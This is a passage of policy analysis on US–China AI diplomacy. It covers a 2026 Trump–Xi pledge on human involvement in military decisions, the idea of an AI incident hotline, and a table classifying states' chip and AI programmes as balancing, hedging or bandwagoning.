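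Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department released its new chip rule. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and that the agreement had nothing to do with competition. In 2024 Xi and Joe Biden had made a narrower statement, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise would be hard to verify, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer made a decision or merely approved what a machine recommended.

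Governments can hold talks like these while balancing against each other. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963 and kept arming for another quarter of a century. A channel for AI incidents could still be valuable if it keeps one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. The arrangement doesn't cover chips, and the broader trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

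### Commerce or balancing?

Governments show their motives most clearly when they give up money or technology. China held back purchases of American chips that its companies had licences to buy. G42 gave up Chinese equipment and investments to get American chips. Most European and Asian programmes have not required a choice like that, so commercial aims explain them nearly as well as distrust of Washington does.

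The classifications in the table are judgements. None of the responses is clearly hard balancing, although the Chinese armed forces could use the chips and models that China is developing.

| Response | Classification | Funded or declared | How far commercial aims explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip programme | Economic prebalancing | Funded | Partly; they explain the investment better than the limits on H200 purchases |
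| Chinese rare-earth controls | Soft balancing | Announced, then mostly suspended | Little |
| Chinese support for open models and a new AI organisation | Soft balancing | Models funded by companies; organisation mostly declared | Largely for the models, less for the organisation |
| European computing and models | Hedging | AI factories funded; gigafactories mostly declared | Largely |
| Gulf data centres | Bandwagoning | Funded | Largely |
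| National programmes in Japan, South Korea, Canada, Britain and India | Hedging | Funded | Largely |
| Joint projects among middle powers | Hedging | Declared | Partly |
| Pax Silica | Bandwagoning | Declared | Partly |
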